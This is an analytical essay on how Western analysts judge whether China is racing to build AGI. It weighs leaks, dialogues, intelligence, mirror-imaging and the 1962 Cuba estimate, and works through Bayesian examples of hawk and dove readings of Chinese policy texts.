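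DeepSeek probably did not stage the leak. The company suspended a new funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his comments, according to Fortune (2026). ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* also points out a remark that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", which a company managing its image would probably not want to publish.

But Liang could have been performing for the people in the meeting, since he was asking them for money and a grand goal helps to justify years without much profit. His own investment is some evidence that he was sincere. Momentum Works reports that he put up about 20 billion yuan of the 50 billion yuan round. The investment also kept him in control of the company, so it is clearer evidence of confidence in DeepSeek than of commitment to AGI.

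The leak added little on whether Liang wants AGI, because he had already said publicly that he does, in a 2024 interview quoted in The Star's *DeepSeek focuses on AGI breakthroughs over quick profits* (2025). It revealed more about how he plans to get there. *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026) ("What did Liang Wenfeng say at the four-hour investor meeting?"), a selection of 52 remarks, reports that he expects AI agents to come first, then models that keep learning, then models that help to build their successors, and finally robots. Many leading Chinese scientists think human-level intelligence needs a body, so on this point Liang's view is closer to Silicon Valley's than to theirs.

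ChinaTalk noted that nobody mentioned the dangers of AGI in four hours. But investors were asking about revenue and chips, so the silence is weak evidence of whether Liang worries about those dangers.

Readers of the leak then made their own selections from it. Li and Wen cut a 34,000-character record to 7,300 characters. Momentum Works published only some of the questions and answers in English, noting that parts of the transcript were sensitive. Feng (2026) emphasised Liang's "restraint" in *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*, while Thompson told American readers that Liang was devoted to building AGI. Liang used restraint to mean forgoing profits and side projects, and he told investors that it made DeepSeek more likely to achieve AGI. Someone who read only about restraint might wrongly conclude that he wanted to slow down.

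Leaks over-represent famous people, because few people would circulate 42 pages of remarks by an unknown planner. They also over-represent material the authorities will tolerate. The state-owned outlet Yicai openly reported the comments by Liang, DeepSeek's founder, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. A transcript that embarrassed Xi might have been removed before many foreigners saw it.

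### Dialogues and interviews

Experts from the two countries also meet in unofficial talks, known as *track-two dialogues*, where they sometimes learn things that nobody would publish. Western analysts had waited years for a new edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, the main Chinese textbook on the subject. At one dialogue, Chinese military participants suggested to Morris that none was coming.

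The Chinese participants are a selected group. Academics have needed their universities' approval for foreign trips since 2016, and universities began extending this rule to online events in 2020. People who speak good English and favour cooperation are probably over-represented on both sides. Officials could also tell participants what to say, and Victor warns that state-sponsored exchanges can be scripted.

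Samm Sacks of the think tank New America heard a typical remark at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after Washington released its AI Action Plan, which begins by announcing a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. If that was true, American racing was making Chinese restraint less likely, as the conditional-racer hypothesis predicts. But a Chinese government that only wanted softer American policy would also be glad for Sacks to hear it. The remark would be stronger evidence if several people made it independently, or if it came with a detail that Beijing would rather keep private.

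Private conversations are more useful when analysts can later check what they were told. Economists at the US Federal Reserve, for instance, adjust their estimates of China's economy partly based on explanations from Chinese officials, which they can compare with later data. But nobody can yet check a Chinese scientist's prediction of how Beijing would respond to an American slowdown in AI development.

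Journalists' interviews have similar weaknesses, because people with something sensitive to say have the most reason to stop talking. In 2022 nearly 40% of foreign correspondents in China said their sources had been harassed, questioned or detained, up from 25% a year earlier.

Many articles about Chinese AI therefore rely on specialists outside the government, who often read the same documents and know one another. Thompson spent two weeks contacting a dozen of them. Matt Sheehan features prominently in both Thompson's article and Transformer's, so a reader who treated the two as independent evidence would be counting one analyst twice.

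### Intelligence

Spies can sometimes obtain what Beijing refuses to publish, but even they have difficulty learning its intentions. Victor distinguishes state secrets, such as a classified war plan, from mysteries, such as the leaders' intentions, which have no concrete answer to steal. He thinks open sources usually provide the basic evidence on mysteries. In the early years of Communist rule, US intelligence analysts understood the Party's inner workings little better than academics and journalists did, and failed to foresee the economic catastrophe of the Great Leap Forward.

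Intelligence over-represents what satellites and intercepts can pick up, such as a large data centre, which is easier to detect than Xi's private opinion of superintelligence. Beijing could also plant a false document or mislead a source it had identified. Victor expects such secret reports to become harder to corroborate because public information is narrowing. Morris, who has worked at the Pentagon, adds that officials may give classified material too much weight because it is classified.

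The public sees even less of this evidence, and only what someone has chosen to release. Michael Studeman, a former head of US naval intelligence, wants intelligence agencies to release material on China's "malign" activities quickly to counter Beijing's propaganda. Such releases might be entirely accurate, but they would leave out any intelligence suggesting that China's aims were limited.

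## Do foreign analysts project their own assumptions onto Beijing?

Even an analyst who could read every Chinese document, including the secret ones, would have to judge how the people who wrote them reason. The easiest assumption is that they reason as the analyst does. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, published by the CIA, Richards Heuer (1999) calls this *mirror-imaging*, which means filling gaps in knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as the United States would in similar circumstances.

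Heuer warns against sentences that begin "if I were a Russian intelligence officer". *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that Harry Krejsa used a similar phrase, "If I were Xi Jinping", when he asked a Washington panel why America's lead in AI had not destabilised relations with China more.

Heuer accepts that analysts who know nothing about how a foreign leader thinks may have no alternative to projecting their own assumptions, but he says they should never put much confidence in the result. In 1977, for example, US intelligence had evidence of what looked like a South African nuclear test site. Many officials tended to dismiss it because South Africa had no enemy it could effectively use a nuclear weapon on. They were applying an American view of South Africa's interests instead of considering how its own government saw them.

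### The 1962 estimate on Cuba

On 19 September 1962, the US intelligence agencies approved a joint estimate of the Soviet military build-up in Cuba. They judged that Moscow mainly wanted to deter an American attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro. They wrote that basing medium- or intermediate-range missiles on the island would be incompatible with past Soviet practice, and that an offensive base might provoke the invasion Moscow hoped to prevent. On 14 October, an American spy plane photographed the missile sites. CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* ranks the estimate among the greatest blunders of its kind in the history of US intelligence.

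Kent, who headed the office responsible for the estimate, defended it in a classified article, *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). The CIA's inspector general had picked out eight reports, from more than a thousand, that could be related to the missiles. Kent thought that at most three of them should have given analysts pause, and none of those had arrived by 19 September. Without direct evidence, his staff relied on precedent. Moscow had been cautious in earlier crises, and they assumed it knew how strongly Americans felt about a communist Cuba. Kent wrote that they missed the decision to deploy the missiles because they "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

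Kent added that his staff had understood Washington better than Khrushchev did. The staff had expected a strong American reaction, and by 28 October the Soviet leaders had realised they had misjudged the United States.

Kent also resented critics who said he should have looked at the world through Soviet eyes, because he considered that the first rule of the job. But Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, argues that Kent's staff never examined their model of a Soviet leader, which was "essentially a Russian-speaking Western rational actor". There is no sign that they checked whether Moscow knew how angry Americans were. They also apparently didn't consider Khrushchev's actual reasoning that operational missiles would stop the United States from acting once it discovered them.

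The estimate was right about the motive. According to Smith, Khrushchev was very worried about losing Cuba to an American invasion, and the wider strategic value of the missiles seems to have come second. In Mastro's terms, Kent's staff identified the outcome Moscow wanted but misjudged the process it would choose. An analyst of Chinese AI could likewise infer correctly that Xi fears dependence on American technology, but wrongly assume that he would respond with a crash programme to build AGI.

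Kent's defence is still partly persuasive. He pointed out that hundreds of estimates had correctly assumed a sensible, well-informed adversary. Someone who always predicted recklessness would have been right about Cuba but wrong about many of those other cases. He also rejected assuming the worst, because policymakers would either stop listening or be frightened into a "drastically wrong" decision. The same objection applies to an American planner who assumes, just to be safe, that China will race to build advanced AI no matter what other countries do.

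### American assumptions about AGI

Matt Sheehan told Thompson that Americans, unlike China's leaders, have always centered their view of AI on AGI. Chan thinks people in Washington tend to assume that China must be racing to AGI because America is. He considers the United States the outlier, and thinks Beijing's view of AI as powerful but not a break with history is closer to much of the world's.

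*National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an American Affairs essay on Chinese industrial policy, calls the assumption that the Chinese think "just like us" America's worst habit. As an earlier example, it cites the belief that China would liberalise politically as its economy developed.

Americans may project onto Beijing their own assumption that AGI will arrive within a few years. Chan contrasts Microsoft's AI chief, who predicted in February 2026 that AI would fully automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, with a senior DeepSeek researcher who warned that AI could take over human work in 10 to 20 years. Chinese officials do set dates for adopting AI, and the State Council's 2025 "AI Plus" plan aims for 70% integration in six key areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030. But Chan finds no official expectation that AGI will arrive soon. A government that thought AGI was 20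 years away would have little reason to panic about an American lead of several months.

That contrast may be fading, at least among companies. By November 2026 the Chinese lab Zhipu (Z.ai) wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and Tencent's chief AI scientist was calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

Americans also tend to assume that the first country to build AGI or superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. Sheehan cites Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has said it would be "all over" if America lost AI to China. Chinese technologists often expect to catch up instead. At a summit at Tsinghua University in early 2026, Tencent's chief AI scientist said that Chinese teams can quickly replicate a technical path once someone has shown that it works, as they did with electric cars. Another speaker, Yang Qiang, pointed to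 the internet, which began in America before China caught up and led in consumer applications.

These are scientists' opinions, and Xi may not share them. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) writes that both governments are certain the country with the most powerful AI will win the coming decades economically and militarily, but he quotes no Chinese official saying so. His account is compatible with Chan's if Beijing believes a lead is valuable but temporary.

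Beijing could believe that AI offers a decisive advantage whether or not it does. Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that AI has no clear finish line and that rivals can copy advances, noting that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. CNAS argues that building AGI first would not automatically bring dominance, since a country would still have to turn it into wealth and power. Both arguments may be correct, but a dove who concluded that China will not race because racing makes no sense would repeat Kent's error about Khrushchev.

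Another American assumption is that AGI will come from software improving itself. Qian describes a different feedback loop that is popular among Chinese researchers. As Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, describes it, engineers first build a "brain" that understands language, images and the physical world, then give it hands and feet, let it act, and use the results to modify the model. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, justifies the physical part by saying that existing data, however vast, contains only what humans have already expressed. A loop that runs through the physical world would take much longer to complete than one that runs through code.

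Qian suspects that each country's picture of AGI reflects the resources it controls. If automated coding were the main path to AGI, China's shortage of chips would be a central bottleneck, so Chinese researchers have a reason to prefer theories in which robots and factories matter more. American laboratories have plenty of chips but less manufacturing to draw on, so they have a reason to prefer theories that emphasize automated coding.

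The theory fits the broad pattern better than it fits individual companies. DeepSeek is also short of chips but shows no clear interest in robots, and Z.ai treats coding agents as central. Qian also accepts a simpler explanation for Beijing's enthusiasm for robots, which is that China has a low birth rate and a shrinking workforce. If Qian is right about the researchers, their interest in software-only self-improvement should grow as China gets more chips.

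Mirror-imaging can cause false reassurance as well as false alarm. An American who equates AGI with software could see China's spending on robots and conclude that nobody there is pursuing AGI. They might overlook the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory that in September 2025 described a system for feeding records of AI agents' work back into their training. The institute said the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network architectures in two days. Qian thinks most technical readers would recognise this as an attempt at recursive self-improvement, but the institute presented it in the language of the state's targets for AI adoption.

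### Treating China as too different

Analysts can also overcorrect by treating China as so different that ordinary rivalry, profit and fear do not motivate it. American Affairs describes a version of this mistake. Before DeepSeek's success in January 2025, many American observers believed that Chinese companies could only copy and would never make their own breakthroughs.

A more recent version is that the Chinese are too practical to care about AGI. In December 2025 the American policy analyst Dean Ball said "thank god" that China did not strike him as that "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and acting accordingly. Martin Chorzempa calls himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese firms take AGI and recursive self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. He notes that Moonshot's stated goal is AGI and globalisation, and that other laboratories talk to investors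 about recursive self-improvement on earnings calls. Thompson adds that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without human intervention.

Chorzempa is describing companies and Sheehan is describing political leaders, so both could be right. Generalising is difficult even about companies. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese firms are starting to believe in AGI but not in superintelligence. Yet Wu told an audience in 2025 that AI would certainly not stop at AGI and would advance to a superintelligence that could improve itself.

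Cultural explanations need similar care. Jordan Schneider, who founded ChinaTalk, told Thompson that science fiction about life after AGI had deeply shaped the people building AI in the West. That may be true, but some Chinese engineers grew up on the same material. *Topology of "China AI"* describes one who leads an open-source project at a large Chinese technology company, loves the television series *Westworld*, and debates on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the American argument about AI risk. He had studied in California and was talking to visiting American writers, so he is not typical, but his example shows that the two technical cultures overlap.

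Commercial motives explain much of what can look like a national philosophy. Chinese laboratories release many of their models openly, and Graylin attributes this to competition between firms struggling to survive. Alibaba wanted customers for its cloud business, DeepSeek wanted to attract researchers, and MiniMax wanted developers to build on its models. American companies in the same position might well do the same.

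Analysts can draw on China's history to overstate either Beijing's similarity to their own governments or its difference from them. In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026) argues that talk of an AI "race" obscures how differently China relates to the technology, because the country has long relied on science to rescue it from foreign aggression and internal collapse. But that history also includes plenty of rivalry and fear, which could make Beijing keener to race. Bequelin recalls that Mao promised in 1957 to overtake Britain and catch up with the United States.

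Differences also don't last forever. Kent's staff assumed that Moscow would be as cautious in 1962 as it had been before, and analysts who treat indifference to AGI as a fixed trait of Chinese leaders make the same kind of assumption. The Politburo has already heard from one scientist who thinks about AGI, and *Qiushi* has since printed a warning about an intelligence explosion.

### Chinese projections onto Washington

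Chinese analysts may be making similar mistakes about America. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents, and gave regulators 60 days to define the term. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Jiang Yuhao, a prominent scholar, responded in a Chinese policy journal by objecting that huge American investment in AI had not made industries outside information technology much more efficient.

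Jiang's criticism is reasonable, but it judges American AI by how far the technology spreads through the economy, which is the standard in Beijing's own plans. Laboratories betting on superintelligence don't expect today's productivity figures to prove them right. A Chinese official who relied on Jiang's argument might underestimate how hard those laboratories will keep trying to build it.

Washington can also look more coordinated from abroad than it is. An article on China-US Focus treats a 2019 executive order and research plan as reinforcing a strategy of leadership in AGI, although their titles mention only artificial intelligence. It then presents Stargate, a private data-centre venture, as the cornerstone of a later executive order. The Chinese experts quoted in Global Times in September saw a company's call to slow down and officials' refusal to do so as two ways of containing China.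 Someone used to a system in which companies follow the Party's line might suspect that a public quarrel in America was staged.

Americans make the corresponding mistake about China. Graylin thinks Washington tends to see Chinese AI as a single state-directed effort, though he says neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. If each government treats the other's companies as arms of the state, each will mistake a founder's ambition for a government decision.

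### Do the remedies work?

Smith concludes from 1962 that knowing about mental traps is not enough to avoid them. He recommends structured techniques, especially Heuer's *analysis of competing hypotheses*. The analyst lists all the plausible explanations, compares each piece of evidence with every one, and tries to reject explanations rather than confirm a favourite.

Heuer illustrates the need to look for disconfirming evidence with an experiment by the psychologist P. C. Wason. People saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them by proposing other sequences and hearing whether they fitted. Most proposed sequences that their first guess predicted, such as 8, 10, 14 for "ascending even numbers". The rule was any three ascending numbers, which they could have discovered by trying odd numbers. Only six of 29 people got the rule right on their first answer, and none of 51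 did when other researchers repeated the experiment. An analyst who searches Chinese speeches for signs that China is racing to build advanced AI, and keeps finding them, is in much the same position as the people who tested sequences their guess predicted.

There is less evidence that the remedy, testing competing hypotheses, works. Heuer cites Frank Stech, who looked for detailed accounts of successful intelligence work and found three, all from the Second World War. One was Alexander George's study of Nazi propaganda analysis, the origin of the methods now used on Chinese official texts. In all three, analysts had tested competing hypotheses against the evidence. But three successes are little evidence of how often the same approach failed, and none was a trial comparing analysts who used it with analysts who did not.

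It is also unclear that the technique would have helped in 1962. Kent's staff did consider the possibility of missiles. They rejected it because of what they believed about Khrushchev, and they would have brought that belief to any table of hypotheses. The same could happen with AI. Suppose Beijing publishes a plan that concentrates on factories and robots, and two analysts who start at even odds disagree only about how Chinese leaders expect to reach AGI:

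| Analyst's assumption about Beijing's route to AGI | Chance of the plan if China is racing | Chance if it is not | Probability of racing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18% |
| Partly through robots | 0.8 | 0.9 | 47% |

Both have compared the hypotheses correctly. The method helps by making them write down the number they disagree on, but they can't use it to determine whose number is right.

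*Red teams*, groups told to think and act like the adversary, have a similar weakness. Kent described an intelligence service that recruited former Communists to a mock Kremlin staff, where they soon produced impeccable Marxist solutions that he thought no Soviet leader would have bothered with. Heuer is more favourable to role playing and says a useful political game can take just one day, but he claims only that it makes players see things in a new light. CNAS recommends an exercise to test when and how Washington might intervene to stop China from building AGI. If the people playing the Politburo took their ideas about AGI from San Francisco's AI community, the exercise would mostly show how Americans expect China to behave.

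Regional expertise is an obvious but imperfect defence against projection. In the South African case, the officials who knew least about the country were especially likely to dismiss the evidence. But the CIA's Soviet experts contributed to the Cuba estimate, and it was still wrong. Smith calls this the "paradox of expertise": specialists can struggle to recognise a radical change in their own field. People who have spent decades reading Chinese industrial plans can readily see that "AI Plus" resembles its predecessors, but they may be slow to notice if the leadership starts to treat AI differently.

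More reading doesn't necessarily help either. Heuer describes an experiment in which eight experienced handicappers predicted the results of 40 past horse races using 5, 10, 20 and then 40 pieces of information that they had chosen themselves. Their average accuracy stayed the same while their confidence rose steadily. Heuer cautions against taking such findings at face value, because new information sometimes does improve a judgment. A document from inside the Politburo would be more useful to an analyst than another speech on the benefits of AI for manufacturing, which might raise the analyst's confidence without improving accuracy.

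One office at the CIA sent its draft reports to three accomplished analysts who worked on other countries or subjects. Heuer thinks they were better at finding hidden assumptions because they had not been immersed in the issue. A similar review of work on Chinese AI would have China specialists question the AI researchers' timelines, and AI researchers question the China specialists' confidence that this technology will be like earlier ones.

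Smith suggests that if Kent's staff had asked how well Moscow understood American anger over Cuba, Washington might have decided to tell the Soviets plainly how angry it was, although he doubts whether that would have changed the forecast about Khrushchev. In the new AI dialogue, American officials could also ask their Chinese counterparts directly what they mean by AGI and when they expect it. The answers might be strategic, but they would give analysts something to compare with their own assumptions.

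Analysts can also learn from being surprised. Heuer advises them to record unexpected events instead of explaining them away. Krejsa did this publicly with his question, since Beijing had reacted less strongly than he thought he would have in Xi's place. His surprise suggested that he had misunderstood something, but it didn't show what.

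## Why do hawks and doves cite the same documents?

The effect of analysts' assumptions is clearest when people with different assumptions read the same text. Hawks and doves both quote the 2017 AI plan, Xi's speeches to the Politburo, local AGI programmes, the "AI Plus" policy and the statements of company founders. Hawks infer from these sources that Beijing seeks AI supremacy whatever America does, while doves infer that its aims are limited or depend on American conduct.

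In October 2025 the Jamestown Foundation argued that AGI had become central to Beijing's AI strategy. It saw frontier research and wide deployment as two parts of a single policy, and so considered it a misunderstanding to call China "application-first". ChinaTalk had reached nearly the opposite conclusion early that year. It staged a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic and sided with the Skeptic, on the grounds that senior policymakers showed no clear sign of expecting AGI soon, there was no central project to build it, and Chinese laboratories had far less money than American ones.

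### The shared evidence

The State Council's 2017 plan listed "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" as a research topic and called for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". The Jamestown Foundation infers that general intelligence was a core research target from the start. But in machine learning, to generalise usually means to perform well on data the system did not see in training, which narrow systems such as face recognition also need to do. ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that officials then spent about $300 million on an "AI megaproject" that ended up funding dozens of small research projects.

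In October 2018 Xi led the Politburo's first study session on AI. At these sessions an expert lectures the leaders, then Xi gives a speech. The scholar Yiyi Lu, quoted in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), says the sessions also send signals to lower officials, build consensus and polish the leaders' image. Xi urged scientists to charge into the "no man's land" at the frontier of AI and make disruptive breakthroughs. The Jamestown article concludes that he was presupposing AGI ambitions without using the term. But in the same speech Xi also said he wanted development "guided by demand and driven by the market", and he listed uses in education, medicine, sport, housing, transport, elderly care, domestic service and public security.

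Bill Bishop (2018), who writes a newsletter on China, gave the session a hawkish reading on the day it happened. He wrote that the Party clearly saw AI as the main technology battleground of the future, and that the winner would gain massive economic, social and military advantages. His reading may well be right, but it doesn't depend on AGI, because a government could want to win in AI for its factories, weapons and police.

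The second session came in April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released its R1 model. Xinhua's readout, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), does not mention AGI, but the Jamestown article treats the session as a tacit endorsement of AGI as something China could now attain. The way the text is presented can also sway readers. The note introducing the English translation begins with Xi's emphasis on achieving superiority in AI, whereas the Chinese headline stresses self-reliance, applications and orderly development.

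Specialists in DigiChina's *Forum* also disagreed about the readout. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, thought it showed that Beijing believes it can win the competition through adoption, without a race to AGI. Johanna Costigan thought policymakers tacitly supported AGI, as long as it was useful and had basic safety mechanisms. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment was most struck by Xi's reference to "unprecedented risks and challenges", which he called Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns yet. Two contributors linked to Concordia AI agreed that the wording was new but thought it amplified existing priorities, and noted that Xi had not specified which risks he meant.

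Paul Triolo reached the most hawkish conclusion, "game on for AI supremacy", but his reasoning better fits a conditional racer. He thought Chinese leaders were responding to American technology controls and to a growing sense that the United States meant to reach AGI first and use the advantage against China. Someone who quoted only his conclusion could use it as evidence that China is an unconditional racer.

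Both sides also cite local programmes. The Jamestown article describes measures that Beijing's city government issued in May 2023 and two competitions that December, all with 通用人工智能, the usual Chinese term for AGI, in their names. The competition in Inner Mongolia drew more than 120 companies, and the one in Anhui drew more than 300 teams. Winning projects in Anhui could receive subsidies worth millions if they settled in the province. ChinaTalk's Skeptic replies that the details of such policies are about health care, government services, city management and self-driving cars. The Jamestown article reports much the same uses in Beijing's measures, so the two sides agree about what the policies contain but disagree about whether the contents or the name reveal their purpose.

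According to the Jamestown Foundation, the "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025 confirm that the leadership treats AGI as a goal. But the State Council (2025) never names AGI in them. Its numerical targets for 2027 and 2030 are for the adoption of AI agents and smart devices such as connected cars, phones, robots and wearables. A hawk can cite passages that support exploring several technical paths and call for breakthroughs in very large computing clusters, but the State Council set no number or deadline for either.

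The Jamestown article would answer that adoption is itself part of the pursuit of AGI, since it brings money and political support. That could be true, but then a government pursuing both goals and a government that cared only about adoption would be about equally likely to publish such a plan. The plan would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, so neither hawks nor doves could use it as evidence about whether China has an AGI programme.

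Company founders speak more plainly. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", and Yan Junjie of MiniMax compared the road to it with the Long March. Alibaba's Wu Yongming made a commercial case for it, saying that wages make up half of global GDP, so a machine with most human abilities would create the world's largest industry. Baidu's Robin Li, by contrast, said that today's most powerful AI is far from AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) says that Chinese companies talk about AGI less than American ones do, with exceptions such as Wu and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng. It attributes their focus on efficiency and adoption partly to chip shortages, so that focus may reflect this constraint more than their goals.

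### Definitions, companies and silence

Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of AGI. ChinaTalk uses a demanding test, under which Chinese leaders must believe that systems surpassing humans in essentially all cognitive work are likely within years, and must be investing accordingly. The Jamestown article includes "AGI-linked targets", "applied AGI" and an industry ministry meeting about "general large models", so almost any official support for large models counts as support for AGI.

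CSET has used both a broad and a narrow definition of AGI. In its study of Chinese scientific papers from 2018 to 2022, CSET equates AGI with "broadly capable" AI. Most of the papers on AI were about routine applications, but a significant body of research dealt with technologies that could lead to AGI. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI are genuine. In a later reply to op-eds by Eric Schmidt and Jack Shanahan, CSET defines AGI as AI that exceeds human cognitive skills in all domains, and says China has not de-emphasised its pursuit of it. The Chinese papers are good evidence that scientists there want broadly capable AI, but weaker evidence that the government wants or expects AI that exceeds humans in all domains.

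The two sides also disagree about whether companies count as "China". The Jamestown Foundation quotes a statement by Alibaba's Wu that AGI is a certainty, and concludes that the Party-state now considers general intelligence attainable. It justifies this inference by describing a system in which the state builds computing centres and sets standards while companies are expected to turn breakthroughs into products. But if Alibaba's confidence is evidence of the state's view, Baidu's doubts should be too, and the article doesn't mention them. ChinaTalk concludes that people who ask "Is China racing to AGI?" wrongly assume that China is a single actor.

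Omissions are also hard to interpret. Helen Toner of CSET noticed that the April 2025 readout did not mention AGI or superintelligence, and took this as one sign that the Politburo was not especially interested in them. She also noticed that it left out large language models and AI agents. Chinese regulators were already licensing chatbots, so the leaders knew about language models, and a readout this general would probably have omitted AGI whatever they thought of it. Suppose leaders who wanted AGI would have left it out with probability 0.85, and leaders who did not want it with probability 0.95. An analyst who initially put the chance that leaders wanted AGI at 50% should then lower it only to 47%.

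*China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, which Loke and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge wrote for The Wire China in September 2025, relied more on official silence. They pointed out that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target, and reported that most influential policy advisers did not think it was imminent. Six months later, the Five-Year Plan included an instruction for officials to explore pathways towards AGI.

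Doves who count a government's silence about AGI as evidence that it doesn't want AGI also have to count a mention as evidence that it does. In the earlier example, a government that wanted AGI but feared chip controls would stay silent with probability 0.7, and one that did not want AGI would stay silent with probability 0.95. Silence therefore lowered the estimated probability that the government wanted AGI from 50% to 42%. The same figures imply that the first government would mention AGI with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.05. A mention is six times as likely from a government that wants AGI, so it would raise the estimate from 50% to 86%.

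A dove could reasonably object that Five-Year Plans mention so many technologies that a government with little interest in AGI might include it with probability 0.2. That would cut the ratio to 0.3/0.2, or 1.5. But such a government would then stay silent with probability 0.8, not 0.95, so silence would have lowered the estimate only to 47%. The objection therefore makes both the mention and the earlier silence weaker evidence.

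### Two analysts and one text

Analysts can also disagree because they started from different beliefs. Suppose a hawk thinks there is an 80% chance that China is racing and a dove thinks there is a 20% chance. Both read an official text and judge that it is 1.5 times as likely to appear if China is racing as if it is not. The hawk's estimate rises to about 86% and the dove's to about 27%. If the dove instead thinks a racing government would have kept quiet, and so judges the text only two-thirds as likely if China is racing as if it is not, the dove's estimate falls from 20% to about 14%.

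| | Before the text | Both assign 1.5 | The dove assigns 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | 80% | 86% | 86% |
| **Dove** | 20% | 27% | 14% |

In the middle column, both analysts become more confident that China is racing, and the gap between them narrows slightly. In the last column, the gap grows from 60 points to more than 70, even though both analysts read the same text and applied Bayes' rule correctly.

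Analysts can start from different views and still converge if they agree on what the evidence is worth. If both assign a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to each of seven independent texts, the dove would end up 81% confident that China is racing and the hawk 99%. If the dove kept assigning each text a ratio of 2/3, the same seven texts would lower the dove's estimate to about 1%. More documents would therefore bring the two closer if they agree on the ratio, but push them further apart if they disagree about whether the texts point towards racing. In that case, they would do better to argue about why a racing government would or would not publish such a text.

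Chinese official texts are seldom independent of one another. Beijing's measures and the competitions in Inner Mongolia and Anhui all came less than a year after the Politburo used 通用人工智能 in April 2023. Provincial officials who want money and approval have a reason to adopt the centre's newest phrase. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is better evidence on this point because it opened in 2020, before the Politburo used the term.

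Suppose ten such texts all repeat a phrase from one meeting, and the meeting warrants a likelihood ratio of 1.5. An analyst who treats the texts as independent will multiply ten ratios of 1.5 and get about 58, which would raise the dove's probability from 20% to 94%. The correct figure is 27%. The repetitions may still be weak evidence, since each province chose to repeat the phrase. If each of the nine later texts had a ratio of 1.05, the combined ratio for all ten would be about 2.3, and the dove's probability would rise to 37%.

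Doves can make the same mistake. Ministries and provinces have often repeated the language of "AI Plus", and an analyst who counted each repetition as new evidence that Beijing cares only about applications would become far too confident.

### Arguments that no text can refute

In ChinaTalk's debate, the Skeptic quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who said that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition" in AI. The Believer dismisses this as diplomatic rhetoric meant to avoid alarming Washington. That may be why Ding said it, but if the Believer treats every ambitious statement as sincere and every restrained one as deception, no statement could count as evidence against a race.

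The Skeptic is not entirely consistent either. The Skeptic called meetings like Liang's with Xi and Premier Li Qiang carefully curated publicity, but took Ding's equally careful words as a sign that Beijing lacks a "race mentality". The Skeptic also cites some conduct as evidence. Baidu showed its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for regulators before releasing it to the public. The wait shows that officials would delay a product to keep control of it, but a government could delay public releases while speeding up research.

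Ambitious and restrained texts cannot both be evidence that China is racing, nor can both be evidence that it isn't. Suppose every official text is one or the other, and a racing government would issue an ambitious one with probability 0.6 and a non-racing government with probability 0.4. An ambitious text then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favor of racing. A restrained text has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, so its ratio is 2/3, which counts against racing. A hawk may instead assume that a racing government would mostly pretend to be restrained, but then restrained texts would become evidence of racing and ambitious ones evidence against it.

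A dove who dismisses ambitious texts as slogans that any Chinese government would publish treats them as equally likely under both hypotheses. In this simple case, restrained texts must then be equally likely under both hypotheses too. So a dove who ignores Xi's talk of winning the advantage in AI for this reason must also ignore his talk of risks.

The Believer also points out that Chinese experts have expressed concern about existential risks from AGI, and argues that nobody would worry about a technology they thought impossible. This argument is partly right, although it sounds circular. Warnings about AGI are some evidence that the people giving them take it seriously. They aren't evidence that China is racing to build it, because a government that feared AGI might prefer that nobody built it.

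ChinaTalk said it would change its view if the government or major investors radically centralised resources and changed their public tone. The Jamestown article predicts, among other things, more prescriptive targets for computing power, model capability and the use of agents. An application-first government might also set targets for computing power and agents, so those two kinds of target would do little to distinguish the hypotheses.

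### The dispute over "What Does China Want?"

Scholars of Chinese foreign policy are having a similar argument about Beijing's aims in general. In *What Does China Want?*, published in the prominent journal International Security, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) analysed 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi's speeches, focusing on the phrases "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". They concluded that China is mainly concerned with its borders, sovereignty and foreign economic relations, and does not seek to replace America as the leading power. This contradicts what they call the conventional wisdom in Washington.

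Kang and his colleagues recognised that the peaceful statements might be insincere. They answered that Beijing teaches the same message in primary schools, so it is at least what China wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, replied that what a government wants its people to believe may differ from what it believes itself, so the data show only what China says it wants.

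Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter's defence of the article, accuses many Western analysts of selection bias for discarding peaceful statements and keeping hostile ones. It also argues that a message the Party repeats to 1.4 billion people constrains its leaders, because visibly contradicting it would damage them politically. The first point is fair, but the second depends on how severe that damage would be, and Chinese survey respondents have been quite tolerant of governments that did not follow through on vague statements.

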